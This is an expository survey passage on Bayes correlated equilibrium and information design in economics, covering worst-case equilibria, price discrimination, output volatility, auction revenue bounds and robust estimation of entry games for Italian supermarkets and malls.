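A modeller who replaces a complicated information structure with a simple one needs to know when the replacement is harmless. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, use common p-belief to define how close two information structures are. The structures are within ε of each other if, under each of them, with probability at least 1 − ε, the players have common (1 − ε)-belief that their beliefs, of all orders, are within ε of beliefs that can occur under both. They prove that this is the weakest notion of closeness that guarantees continuity, meaning that a small enough change in information changes equilibrium outcomes only slightly.

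By this measure, the mediator's messages are close to complete information. When θ = 0.4 and both messages arrive, which they nearly always do, it is common 99.9%-belief that both arrived. The email exchange is far from complete information, although the players' beliefs usually match those under complete information up to the several-hundredth order.

In simpler settings, the ordinary comparison of probabilities is enough. Bergemann and colleagues list four such cases: a single player, players who always receive the same signal, players with independent signals, and structures limited to the same finite list of signals. An analyst who changes the accuracy of a survey from 80% to 81% therefore doesn't need to worry about contagion.

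They also show that simple information structures can come arbitrarily close to any other information structure. In a simple structure, each player has finitely many signals, and no two of a player's signals lead to the same belief about the state. The email game's structure is not simple, because a player is equally certain that θ = 0.4 after seeing 10 messages or 500. But a simple structure in which the player's confidence differs very slightly between those cases can reproduce nearly the same behaviour.

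### When players choose the worst equilibrium

Contagion can help somebody who wants the firms to invest. Suppose a government wants at least one of the two firms to invest as often as possible, with x = 0.5 and a 1% chance of the subsidy. If it can count on its preferred equilibrium, it doesn't need to do anything, because both firms investing every time is an equilibrium when they have no further information. The highest probability in the BCE range is therefore 100%. But staying out whenever there is no subsidy is also an equilibrium, so a government that fears the worst should choose the signals that make investment most likely in the worst equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris point out that the chain of cases solves this problem. With it, the government can guarantee investment with a probability arbitrarily close to 2%, but no higher.

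With the simplest public signal, the government would announce "invest" whenever there is a subsidy and in about 0.5% of the other cases. This would guarantee investment about 1.5% of the time. Private signals add another half a percentage point, because each firm can then draw confidence from a different neighbouring case.

Obedient recommendations cannot rule out the bad equilibrium. Suppose the government told both firms to invest in every numbered case, without revealing which case it was. Firm 2 would then think a subsidy only 51% likely. If it expected firm 1 to invest only when subsidised, its expected payoff from investing would be 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 = −0.235, so it would stay out. Firm 1 would then be right to stay out when it had no subsidy. Merging the signals therefore keeps the good equilibrium but lets the bad one back in. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*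 (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) shows the same problem in a version of the email game. If one records only which actions finally survive for each player, the information that drove the eliminations is lost, and some eliminated actions return. For games with two actions, the paper shows that it is enough to also record the round in which each action is eliminated.

Where one player's investment makes investing more attractive to the others, there is a shorter calculation. Gossner and Veiel credit Morris and co-authors with a condition called sequential obedience. Imagine that the government names investors one at a time in a random order, and tells nobody their place in it. Each firm must be willing to invest when named, on the assumption that only the firms named earlier will invest. In the example, let s be the probability that there is no subsidy and the government names firm 1 and then firm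 2, and let t be the probability that it names them in the opposite order without a subsidy. With a subsidy it names firm 1 first. The conditions are

0.5t ≥ s for firm 1, and 0.5(1% + s) ≥ t for firm 2.

The largest values that satisfy both are s = ⅓% and t = ⅔%. Adding the 1% chance of a subsidy gives 2%, the same limit as before, without any infinite chain.

The method also shows how much an optimistic maximum depends on equilibrium selection. In the earlier example, two firms each earn 0.55 from investing in the good state, lose 1 in the bad state, and gain an extra 0.1 if both invest. The BCE maximum was an average of 1.72 investors. Under sequential obedience, the bonus goes only to the firm named second. Averaged over the two positions in the order, investing is worth 0.60 in the good state and −0.95 in the bad one, so the firms can invest in at most 0.60/0.95, or 63%, of bad states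 instead of 72%. The government can guarantee an average of nearly 1.63 investors, so only about 0.09 of the 1.72 depends on which equilibrium the firms choose.

An analyst who wants only the range of possible behaviour does not need this correction, because the BCE already include both good and bad equilibria. The correction matters when the analyst presents the top of the range as what a disclosure policy would achieve. Sometimes an analyst learns more by pairing the worst signals with the best equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris cite Carroll's work on the smallest gains from trade that a buyer and a seller might obtain under any information. Carroll assumes that they play the best equilibrium, because refusing to trade is always an equilibrium and so the worst one would always give zero gains.

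### Whitmeyer's theorem

A designer might value a set of signals at the average of its best and worst equilibria, rather than at either extreme. Whitmeyer allows any rule whose value always lies between the worst and the best equilibrium and does not jump when the set of equilibrium payoffs changes slightly. Under his theorem of November 2026, obedient recommendations are enough in every finite game of incomplete information only if the value is that of the best equilibrium. A designer who puts 99% of the weight on the best equilibrium and 1% on the worst will therefore do worse in some game if she uses recommendations alone.

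His proof builds on a game with two agents. Nature independently draws one of two actions as each agent's target. It also randomly assigns two roles, here called leader and follower, although both agents act at the same time. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower hits the target | Follower misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader hits the target | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leader misses | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

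The designer gets 1 if both agents hit their targets, 0 if both miss, and −½ if only one hits. To get 1, she must tell each agent his target. With two actions, she has only two possible recommendations, and she needs both to identify the target, so she cannot also reveal the role.

An agent who knows his target but not his role averages over the two roles. He expects 0 if both agents hit or both miss, and −1 if only one hits. Both hitting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both missing, where each agent does the opposite of what the designer recommends and would strictly lose by switching alone. If the designer also announces the roles, the leader always does better by hitting. The follower then does better by hitting too, so the bad equilibrium disappears. A designer who averages the values of the best and worst equilibria values the recommendations alone at ½ and the fuller signals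 at 1.

With complete information, a pure pessimist can also rely on recommendations, because no signals can eliminate the worst equilibrium. Players who already know the state can ignore every signal and play any equilibrium of the original game. In the investment game with x above 1, the right signals can rule out both firms staying out if there is a 1% chance of a subsidy, but no signals can do so if everybody knows for certain that there is none.

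In some games, equilibrium selection causes no trouble. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) studies games with so many players that no single player affects the result. When an action becomes less attractive as more people choose it, as with drivers choosing among congested roads, every equilibrium under a given information structure produces the same traffic. Recommendations alone can then guarantee any BCE, exactly or as a close approximation. The same holds when a large number of firms decide whether to enter a market in which each entrant lowers the price. With two firms, which one enters can still differ between equilibria, as it did in the entry game. And if an action becomes more attractive as others join, as on a new platform that needs users, there can be several equilibria even with a very large number of players.

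## Judging how much can be said: prices, output swings and auctions

After computing the range of outcomes over all information structures, an analyst must judge whether it is narrow enough to be useful. Its width can differ greatly between quantities in the same game. The table compares the range with the two benchmark predictions for five quantities worked out below. In the last row, bidders can learn only about their own values.

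| Quantity | No information | Complete information | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist's profit per customer | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| The average customer's gain | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Variance of average output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Revenue from a first-price auction, two bidders | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Revenue from a second-price auction, five bidders | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

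The benchmarks give both ends of the range only for the monopolist's profit. In the first-price auction they predict exactly the same revenue, but revenue can fall to a third of that, so an analyst who compared only the benchmarks could wrongly conclude that information doesn't matter.

### Price discrimination

A monopolist sells a good that costs nothing to make. A third of the customers value it at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. Each customer knows her own value and buys one unit if the price is at most that value. If the seller cannot tell customers apart, it charges everyone 2 and earns 4/3 per customer, because a price of 1 or 3 would earn only 1. Customers with a value of 3 gain 1 each, so the average gain across all customers is 1/3. If the seller knows every customer's value, it charges each customer that value and earns 2 on average, and the customers gain nothing.

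A real seller may know something in between, such as customers' ages or postcodes, and charge different groups different prices. Whatever the seller knows, customers cannot lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than 4/3, because it can ignore its data and charge everyone 2. Profit and customers' gains cannot total more than 2, the average value of the good. On a graph with customers' average gain on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis, these limits form a triangle with corners at (0, 4/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (0, 2). Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, prove that every point in the triangle can occur under some division of the market, and that the same is true for other distributions of values.

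With 18 customers, six at each value, a single way of dividing them into groups reaches both bottom corners. Bergemann and Morris use this division in their survey, though they label the last group as if it contained customers with a value of 1.

| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Most profitable prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
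| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In group A, the seller can sell 12 units at 1, six at 2 or four at 3, and earns 12 at any of these prices. Its total profit from the three groups is 24, or 4/3 per customer, the same as with no information. If it charges the lowest of its most profitable prices in each group, all 18 customers buy and gain 12 in total, or 2/3 each. If it charges the highest, only nine buy and none of them gains anything. The seller is indifferent between these prices, but a slightly different division of the customers would make it strictly prefer the low ones while barely reducing the customers' gain.

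The general proof uses the fact that if 2 is a most profitable price in each of two markets, it is also a most profitable price when they are combined. The set of markets where 2 is a most profitable price is therefore convex. Its corners are markets like A, B and C, in which every value present is an equally profitable price. Any market in the set is a weighted average of corners, so it can be split into groups like these corners. To reach a point inside the triangle, one can randomly assign customers to two or three pools and divide each pool differently.

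An analyst who knows only that a seller has some data about its customers therefore cannot say whether the customers gain or lose from it. The benchmarks don't help much either, since customers can gain twice as much as they do when the seller has no information. In the example, nobody pays more than 2 under the low prices, so no customer is worse off than under a single price.

The working paper *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) suggests who might create such a division. An internet company that sells its data to retailers would want to sell as much detail as possible. If it instead gave the data away to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator, it would choose groups like A, B and C. But it would have to put some customers with a value of 3 in group A, where they pay 1, and others in group B, where they pay 2, choosing at random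 because these customers are otherwise identical. Customers would also have a reason to make their values look low.

The range is smaller if the seller can use only certain data. Earlier research, beginning with Pigou in 1920, mostly compared one given division of the market with a single price. Pigou showed that if two groups have straight-line demand and both buy at the single price, charging them separate prices leaves total sales unchanged and reduces the total gains from trade. An analyst who knows which customer records a seller holds should compute the range for divisions based on those records, because the full triangle also covers many divisions the seller could never make.

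### Aggregate volatility

Suppose a very large number of similar firms each choose how much to produce. Firm i's ideal output is θᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where θ is a shock common to all firms, such as a change in national demand, and εᵢ is the firm's own shock. The shocks are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_θ² and σ_ε². Outputs are measured as deviations from their usual level, so all averages are zero. For now, no firm cares what the others produce, so each chooses its best guess of its own ideal output.

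With no information, every firm produces its usual amount and average output never changes. With complete information, each firm produces θᵢ. The firms' own shocks cancel out across the economy, so average output A equals θ and has variance σ_θ². If both shocks have variance 1, the benchmarks for the variance of average output are 0 and 1.

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015), in *Information and volatility*, show that average output varies most when firms confuse the two shocks. Suppose each firm observes only the mixture sᵢ = θ + kεᵢ. Its best guess of θᵢ is b × sᵢ, where b is the covariance of θᵢ with the signal divided by the signal's variance:

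b = (σ_θ² + kσ_ε²) / (σ_θ² + k²σ_ε²).

Average output is then bθ. If k = 1, the signal reveals the firm's ideal output and b = 1. If k is smaller, a signal of 1 could come from a common shock of 1 or from an own shock of 1/k, which is larger. Because the firm allows for both possibilities, it may produce more than 1. If the shock is common, all firms overproduce together in this way. When both variances are 1, b reaches its maximum of about 1.207 at k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The variance of average output is then 1.207², or about 1.46.

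No other information can produce a larger variance, and obedience explains why. A firm that knows only its recommended output aᵢ must find that it is the best guess of θᵢ, which implies that the covariance of aᵢ with θᵢ equals the variance of aᵢ. Split aᵢ into average output A and the firm's deviation from it, and let X and Y be the standard deviations of these two parts. The variance of aᵢ is X² + Y². Only A can covary with the common shock, and only the deviation can covary with the firm's own shock, so the covariance is at most Xσ_θ + Yσ_ε. Therefore

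X² + Y² ≤ Xσ_θ + Yσ_ε.

This leaves most room for X when Yσ_ε − Y² is as large as possible. That happens at Y = σ_ε/2, where the expression equals σ_ε²/4. Solving X² − σ_θX ≤ σ_ε²/4 gives

Var(A) = X² ≤ ¼ (σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + σ_ε²))².

The mixed signal with the best k reaches this limit exactly. (Bergemann and colleagues describe the limit as linear in the variance of firms' own shocks. In the formula, it rises by about ½ for each unit of that variance at first, and by about ¼ once the variance is large.)

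As the common shock becomes very small, both benchmarks approach zero, but the limit approaches σ_ε²/4. If σ_ε = 1 and σ_θ = 0.01, the worst signal gives a firm's own shock a weight of about 0.01, and the firm multiplies the signal by about 50. A shared measurement error can have the same effect even without a common shock. Suppose every firm estimates its own demand from data with the same error, which has variance 1. Each firm then halves its reading, so average output moves by half the error and has a variance of 1/4. An analyst who relied on the benchmarks would wrongly look for the cause in national demand.

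Firms may also care about average output, for example because they compete for customers. Bergemann and Morris represent this with the linear best response

aᵢ = (1 − r) Eᵢ[θᵢ] + r Eᵢ[A],

where Eᵢ is the firm's expectation given what it knows. If r is positive, a firm wants to produce more when others do, and if r is negative, it wants to produce less. For any r below 1, the same steps as before give the limit

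¼ (σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + (1 − r)σ_ε²))².

With both variances equal to 1, this limit is 1.24 for r = 0.5 and 1.87 for r = −1, while complete information still gives 1. If an economist measured a variance of 3 in an economy with these shocks, confusion about the shocks could not fully explain it.

In some markets, price volatility has a useful limit but market power does not. *Information, market power, and price volatility* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2021) studies traders who each submit a schedule of how much they would buy at every price. With information arbitrarily close to complete, market power can be almost zero or so large that nobody trades. Yet the variance of the price is always below the variance of the common shock. This result differs from the output example, probably because each trader's purchase can depend on the market price, which reflects what the others know.

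### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose two bidders compete for drilling rights that are worth the same amount v to both of them, and v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller sets no minimum price. If the bidders have no information about v beyond this, both bid its average value, ½. If both know v exactly, both bid v. In either case, the seller's revenue averages ½ and the bidders' profit averages zero.

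Revenue falls if the bidders have different information. In a case that Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber solved in 1983, one bidder knows v and the other knows nothing. The informed bidder bids v/2 and the uninformed one bids a random amount between 0 and ½. If the uninformed bidder bids b, she wins when v is below 2b. The rights are then worth b on average, so she breaks even whatever she bids. On average, the informed bidder earns 1/6 and the seller gets 1/3.

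The lowest revenue that any information could produce is a result of *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (2017). In a short introduction to that paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris derive it for this example. Suppose the winning bid is β(v), which rises with v, and each bidder is equally likely to win at every value. A bidder could pick some value w and bid β(w) whenever she had planned to bid less. If the true value x is above w, this changes nothing. If x is below w, she now always wins. Half the time she would have won anyway, and she pays β(w) − β(x) more than necessary. The other half of the time she would have lost, and she now gains x − β(w). The change does not pay if

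½ ∫₀ʷ (β(w) − β(x)) dx ≥ ½ ∫₀ʷ (x − β(w)) dx,

which rearranges to

β(w) ≥ (1/2w) ∫₀ʷ (x + β(x)) dx.

Since bids cannot be negative, the right-hand side is at least w/4, so the winning bid is at least a quarter of the value for every value w. Putting β(x) ≥ x/4 back into the formula raises this lower bound to 5w/16, and repeating the step with the new bound raises it to 21w/64. The bounds approach w/3, so the winning bid is at least a third of the value and average revenue is at least 1/6.

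Bergemann and colleagues prove that the limit also holds when the winning bid is not a fixed function of the value. The probability that the winning bid is below b is at most 3b, whatever the bidders know, so the winning bid falls below 0.1 at most 30% of the time.

Some signals produce exactly this minimum. Suppose each bidder receives an independent signal that is below s with probability √s, and the value of the rights equals the higher of the two signals. Each bids a third of her signal. A bidder who wins learns that her rival's signal was lower, so the rights are worth exactly her own signal. If she raised her bid, she would sometimes beat a rival with a higher signal and win rights worth more, but she would pay more every time she won. These effects cancel exactly, so a bidder with signal s expects to earn ⅔s√s whether she makes her equilibrium bid or any higher bid up to ⅓.

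A seller who knew that the bidders had these signals could earn more by offering the rights at a fixed price of 1/3. Even a bidder with a signal of 0 would expect the rights to be worth 1/3, the average of the other bidder's signal, so the seller would always earn 1/3. But this price guarantees less revenue than the auction does. If both bidders learned only whether the value was above 0.66, they would refuse to pay 1/3 whenever it was not, and revenue would average only 0.11.

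Adding bidders raises the minimum only slightly. With N bidders it is (N − 1)/(2(2N − 1)), which is about 0.24 for ten bidders and never exceeds ¼. A seller who knows nothing about the bidders' information can therefore count on no more than half the average value of the rights, even with a thousand bidders.

The minimum also assumes that bidders make full use of their information. Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, relaxes this assumption for software that adjusts its bids by trial and error. Many such programs guarantee only that no single fixed bid would have earned more on average over all past auctions. Suppose the rights are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two programs both bid 0 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Each earns 1/6 on average. A program that always bid slightly more than 1/3 would win every auction, but it would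 overpay for worthless rights half the time and so earn no more than 1/6. Neither program would therefore earn more by switching to a fixed bid. But a bidder who knew that the rights were worth 1 would bid slightly more in that case.

When v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this weaker requirement lowers the minimum revenue for two bidders from 0.167 to 0.047. In the worst case, both programs bid zero whenever v is below 0.67. With ten bidders, the minimum falls only from 0.237 to 0.192. A seller who expects only a few automated bidders should therefore not rely on the higher minimum.

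### When bidders value the good differently

Suppose instead that each of two bidders has her own value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction where each knows only her own value, both bid half of it and average revenue is 1/3, the same as when each knows both values. If bidders might not know their own values, the general formula of Bergemann and colleagues gives a minimum average revenue of 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.10, and the maximum is 2/3.

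The good may even always go to the bidder who values it less. Suppose each bidder sees only the other's value and bids half of it. The bidder with the lower value then bids more and wins. She breaks even on average, and would do so with any other bid up to ½. (Bergemann and colleagues write that each bids the full value she sees, but then the winner would always pay more than the good was worth to her.) This cannot happen if bidders know their own values. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Syrgkanis and Tardos showing that bidders who know their own independent values achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the greatest possible gains from trade. An analyst who can defend the assumption that bidders know their own values can therefore say much more about how efficiently the auction allocates the good.

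In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Without further assumptions, the seller cannot count on any revenue, even if bidders know their own values. One bidder could bid more than anyone would pay while the rest bid zero, and no bidder could gain by changing only her own bid. But a bidder can never do better than to bid what she expects the good to be worth to her. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, assume that bidders bid this way, that their values are independent, and that each learns only about her own value, from the same kind of signal. They find every possible combination of revenue and bidders' gains under these assumptions.

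For five bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, revenue is 0.5 if they have no information and 0.667 if they all know their own values. Revenue is highest, at about 0.686, if bidders below the 58th percentile learn their exact values and the others learn only that they are above it. On average, about two of the five are in the top group, and since everyone in that group bids the same amount, the winner often pays her full bid. The seller gains only 0.02 over full information, but the bidders lose about 0.08, because the good no longer always goes to the bidder who values it most.

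Revenue is lowest, at about 0.486, if only bidders above roughly the 94th percentile learn their exact values. Revenue can therefore range from 0.486 to 0.686, which is only slightly wider than the interval between the benchmarks. The bidders' total gain is less predictable. It is zero with no information and 0.167 with full knowledge of values, but reaches 0.226 if only the top quarter learn their exact values.

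These narrow ranges depend on fixed auction rules. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a seller who chooses the rules and the bidders' information together. To maximise revenue, that seller always uses the same signal for different values, so bidders never learn their values exactly. Full disclosure can be best when the seller controls only the information and sells goods of different qualities by fixed rules. An analyst who knows that a seller controls both the rules and the information can therefore rule out full disclosure, but should not assume that the rules will stay the same when the information changes.

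## Estimating payoffs when the players' information is unknown

The ranges so far were computed with the players' payoffs known. When an analyst has to infer payoffs from behaviour, the estimates depend on what the players knew. A firm that opens next to a rival may lose little from the competition, or it may not have expected the rival to come.

### How a false assumption distorts an estimate

In the entry game, firm i earns eᵢ if it enters alone and eᵢ − d if its rival enters too. Suppose the true d is 0.5 and each firm sees only its own draw. The analyst knows everything about the payoffs except d. For any d between 0 and 1, each firm enters with probability 1/(2 + d) in equilibrium, so both enter with probability 1/(2 + d)², which is 16% when d = 0.5.

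An analyst who assumes that firms have complete information and do not randomise will conclude that both enter only if both draws exceed d, which happens with probability ((1 − d)/2)². Setting this equal to 0.16 gives d = 0.2, so the analyst estimates a rivalry effect of −0.2 instead of −0.5. Complete information produces the fewest duopolies for any given rivalry effect, so the analyst can match the observed number only with a weaker effect.

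Now suppose a regulator plans to make all firms' payoffs public and asks what share of markets will then have two shops. The analyst believes the firms already know each other's payoffs, so predicts the share will stay at 16%. In fact it will fall to 6.25%.

The reverse error, assuming own-payoff information when the firms have complete information, gives a different result. Both firms enter 6.25% of the time, but the analyst predicts 1/(2 + d)² for an effect of −d, which falls from 25% at d = 0 to 11% at d = 1. No effect between 0 and −1 fits. If the analyst allowed larger effects, the estimate would be −2, four times the true value.

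Magnolfi and Roncoroni make the same comparison and add the case in which firm 1 sees both payoffs and firm 2 sees only its own. The true effect is −0.5 throughout. The first three rows of the table use only the share of markets with two firms, and the last row uses all the frequencies.

| What the analyst assumes | Truth: complete information | Truth: firm 1 sees both payoffs | Truth: own-payoff information |
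|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Firm 1 sees both payoffs | −0.72 to −0.63 | −0.54 to −0.47 | −0.29 to −0.26 |
| Own-payoff information | nothing fits | nothing fits | −0.50 |
| Only that firms know at least their own payoffs | −1 to −0.47 | −1 to −0.31 | −1 to −0.33 |

(For the first cell of the second row, their working paper gives −0.82 to −0.72, but an effect of −0.82 would put two firms in fewer than 5% of markets, not 6.25%.) In the first three rows, an analyst who assumes the firms know more than they do always underestimates the rivalry effect. Magnolfi and Roncoroni warn that the direction of the error is harder to predict in models with more actions and parameters.

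### When a wrong model fits perfectly

The analyst who estimated −0.2 could have found the mistake by counting empty markets. If players have complete information and do not randomise, a market stays empty only if both draws are negative, which happens 25% of the time regardless of the rivalry effect. The true share is 36%. Magnolfi and Roncoroni note that in this simple game, using all the frequencies always exposes a false assumption about information.

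This protection can disappear if the analyst also doesn't know how profitable the markets are in general, and so adds a constant c, to be estimated, to each firm's payoff from entering. Under complete information, the share of empty markets is then ((1 − c)/2)², and the share with two firms is ((1 + c − d)/2)². Setting c = −0.2 and d = 0 gives the right values for these shares, 36% and 16%, and also the right share of markets in which each firm is alone, 24%.

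The false model now fits every frequency exactly, but it implies that rivals do not harm each other. A firm that cannot see its rival's draw expects the rival to enter 40% of the time, so it expects competition to reduce its profit by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The true c is zero, but the analyst has mistaken this expected loss for low profitability. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the false model already fits exactly.

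The reverse error, assuming that firms see only their own draws when they have complete information, is easier to catch. If firms see only their own draws, and the draws are independent, their entry decisions must be independent too. Under complete information, with the two firms equally likely to be the lone entrant where either could be, each enters 40.6% of the time and both enter 6.25% of the time. Independent decisions at the same entry rates would put both firms in 16.5% of markets. Adding a constant cannot remove this discrepancy, although allowing the firms' draws to be correlated might.

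### Keeping every payoff that some information could explain

Magnolfi and Roncoroni estimate payoffs without assuming a particular information structure. Their identified set contains every value of the payoff parameters for which some information structure could have led the firms to behave as they did.

BCE makes this question manageable. Let P(a) be the observed frequency of each combination of actions a. For a candidate d, the analyst looks for a BCE μ(a, e) that reproduces these frequencies:

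Σ μ(a, e) = P(a) for every a, summing over the pairs of draws e.

Each firm knows at least its own draw, eᵢ. A firm told to enter will therefore do so if it then thinks its rival will enter with probability at most eᵢ/d, and a firm told to stay out will do so if it then thinks this probability is at least eᵢ/d. If the analyst replaces the continuous draws with a grid, they can check each candidate with a linear program.

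The candidate −0.2 fails this test. If d were 0.2, any firm with a draw above 0.2 would always enter, because it would profit even against a rival. Such draws occur 40% of the time, and each firm enters in exactly 40% of markets, so firms with lower draws could never enter. But a firm with a draw of 0.19 would know that its rival enters 40% of the time and would expect to earn 0.19 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11 by entering, so it would not obey a recommendation to stay out. No information explains why such firms stay out, so −0.2 cannot be the true effect.

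The true value always passes, because the firms' equilibrium produces some BCE whatever they know. But the set of values that pass can be wide. When the firms actually have own-payoff information, it runs from −0.33 to −1, the largest effect that Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider. Their computed sets are also slightly too wide in places, probably because their program uses a grid and tolerates small misfits. With complete information, for example, firms whose draws both exceed d always enter together, so a duopoly share of 6.25% rules out any effect weaker than −0.50, but their table gives −0.47 as the limit.

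The analyst can still answer the regulator's question when the set of possible values of d is wide. If payoffs become public and firms do not randomise, the share of markets with two shops will be ((1 − d)/2)², which is between 0 and 11% for d between 0.33 and 1. The analyst can therefore predict that this share will fall from 16% to 11% or less, whereas the analyst who assumed complete information predicted no change. The share of empty markets will fall from 36% to 25% for every d in the set.

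### What narrows the set

The most useful data come from markets where something affects one firm but not the other. Suppose a planning rule keeps firm 2 out of some towns, a large subsidy guarantees that it enters others, and firm 1 knows about both policies. In the first group of towns, firm 1 enters whenever e₁ is positive, which is 50% of the time. In the second, it enters whenever e₁ exceeds d, which is 25% of the time if d = 0.5. The difference between these entry rates identifies d whatever firm 1 knows about firm 2's payoffs, because firm 2's action is certain. These data would also rule out the false model with no rivalry effect, which predicts the same entry rate in both groups.

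Few data sets contain such extreme cases, but milder ones also narrow the identified set. Magnolfi and Roncoroni simulate a game in which firms have complete information, the true rivalry effects are −1, and each firm has an observable characteristic that shifts its profits. If the characteristic takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the identified set for each effect runs from −2.19 to −0.82. If it takes the values −3, 0 and 3, the set shrinks to between −1.06 and −0.88.

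It is harder to learn whether the firms' unobserved payoffs are correlated. Two chains may open in the same towns because both find them profitable, or because both received the same encouraging report. In another simulation, the true correlation is 0.8, but the set of possible values runs from 0.12 to 0.8.

An analyst could also drop the assumption that firms are in equilibrium, but that would make the set even larger. In an example with two unknown rivalry effects, Magnolfi and Roncoroni find that assuming only one or two steps of reasoning about the rival puts no limit on how strong the effects could be.

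### Malls and supermarkets in Italy

Magnolfi and Roncoroni apply their method to a policy dispute over large Italian shopping malls. Critics say that the malls' grocery shops drive out local supermarkets. Defenders reply that malls offer something different and bring customers to the area. The study was published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2023, but the detailed figures below are from the December 2019 working paper.

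The data cover 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013. The markets are based on commuting areas and exclude the largest cities. Only supermarkets with at least 1,500 square metres of floor space count. A large mall is a shopping centre with at least 50 shops, including a grocery shop, and 63 of the markets have one. These markets average 3.8 supermarkets, compared with 1.5 in the others, but they also have more than twice the population. In a simple regression that adjusts for market size and region, a mall is associated with 0.44 fewer supermarkets, a difference that could be due to chance.

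The model has three players:

- the cooperatives, Coop Italia and Conad;
- independent Italian groups such as Esselunga and Bennet;
- the French multinationals Auchan and Carrefour.

A player counts as entering a market if any of its companies has at least one large supermarket there. Its profit depends on the size of the market, whether the market is in the player's home region, whether there is a mall, which other players enter, and a factor that the analyst cannot observe. This factor may be correlated across players.

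It is unclear how much companies in this industry know about each other. Local authorities may require a company to build roads or a car park, and these terms are usually negotiated in private. Some companies may also be better than others at learning about their rivals. Magnolfi and Roncoroni therefore assume only that each company knows at least its own profits, the distribution of the others' profits and the market characteristics in the data. They compare the results with those they get by assuming complete information or own-payoff information. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means lower profits, though the numbers do not convert directly into euros.

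| Effect | Weak assumptions (BCE) | Complete information | Own-payoff information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives on their rivals | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
| Italian groups on their rivals | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
| French groups on their rivals | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |
| Malls on cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 | −2.03 to −1.19 |
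| Malls on Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
| Malls on French groups | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 | −1.30 to −0.46 |
| Correlation of unobserved profits | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.99 | assumed to be zero |

Assuming complete information rules out the strongest rivalry effects, as the entry game suggests. It also implies that malls hurt two of the three players, whereas under weak assumptions malls could help or hurt each of them. Under complete information, correlated profits explain almost all of the players' tendency to enter the same markets, because the assumption leaves no room for correlated signals.

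The own-payoff estimates are implausible, since they imply that players gain when a French supermarket opens nearby. But the information assumption may not be the only cause. To use a standard method, Magnolfi and Roncoroni also had to assume that the players' unobserved profits are independent. If some towns are attractive to everyone for reasons the data do not record, a model that assumes independence will wrongly attribute the players' shared interest in these towns to a benefit from each other's presence.

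Magnolfi and Roncoroni conclude that rival supermarkets seem to hurt the players more than malls do. This is plausible but uncertain, because the intervals for the two kinds of effect overlap even under weak assumptions.

In theory, the values that fit under complete information are a subset of those that fit under BCE, but the estimates do not follow this pattern. For example, the complete-information estimates allow malls to have an effect of −4.39 on the French groups, which is outside the BCE interval. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that this may be due to sampling error, or that the complete-information model may be false, in which case no value would truly fit and the estimates could fall anywhere.

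BCE removes only the error that comes from wrong assumptions about players' information. The model still assumes that the location of malls is unrelated to the unobserved profits of supermarkets. Magnolfi and Roncoroni defend this assumption by arguing that malls draw shoppers from a much wider area and that suitable land is scarce. If developers nevertheless prefer towns where supermarkets are unprofitable, the model will overstate how much malls harm supermarkets. It also cannot detect competition within a group, because it treats a market with one Italian supermarket the same as a market with five.

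### Removing malls from eight small markets

Eight small markets in the data have a large mall but no supermarket. Magnolfi and Roncoroni ask what would happen if regulation had kept the malls out. Under weak assumptions, each set of payoffs in the confidence set allows many equilibria, so they calculate the highest probability of an outcome in any equilibrium, with and without the mall. They then average over the eight markets. The table shows the change in percentage points when the mall is removed.

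| Outcome | Weak assumptions (BCE) | Complete information | Own-payoff information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No player enters | −24 to +27 | −56 to +4 | −34 to −23 |
| At least two players enter | −42 to +24 | +7 to +40 | +20 to +27 |

The complete-information and own-payoff results both suggest that banning malls would make competition between local supermarkets more likely. Under weak assumptions about what the players know, the results do not show whether competition would become more or less likely. Magnolfi and Roncoroni see no clear case for restricting malls.

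These figures describe changes in the highest possible probability, which can rise while the actual probability falls. Regulators may care about the maximum if they can encourage firms to settle on the equilibrium the regulators prefer. A regulator without that influence needs the whole range of possible probabilities.

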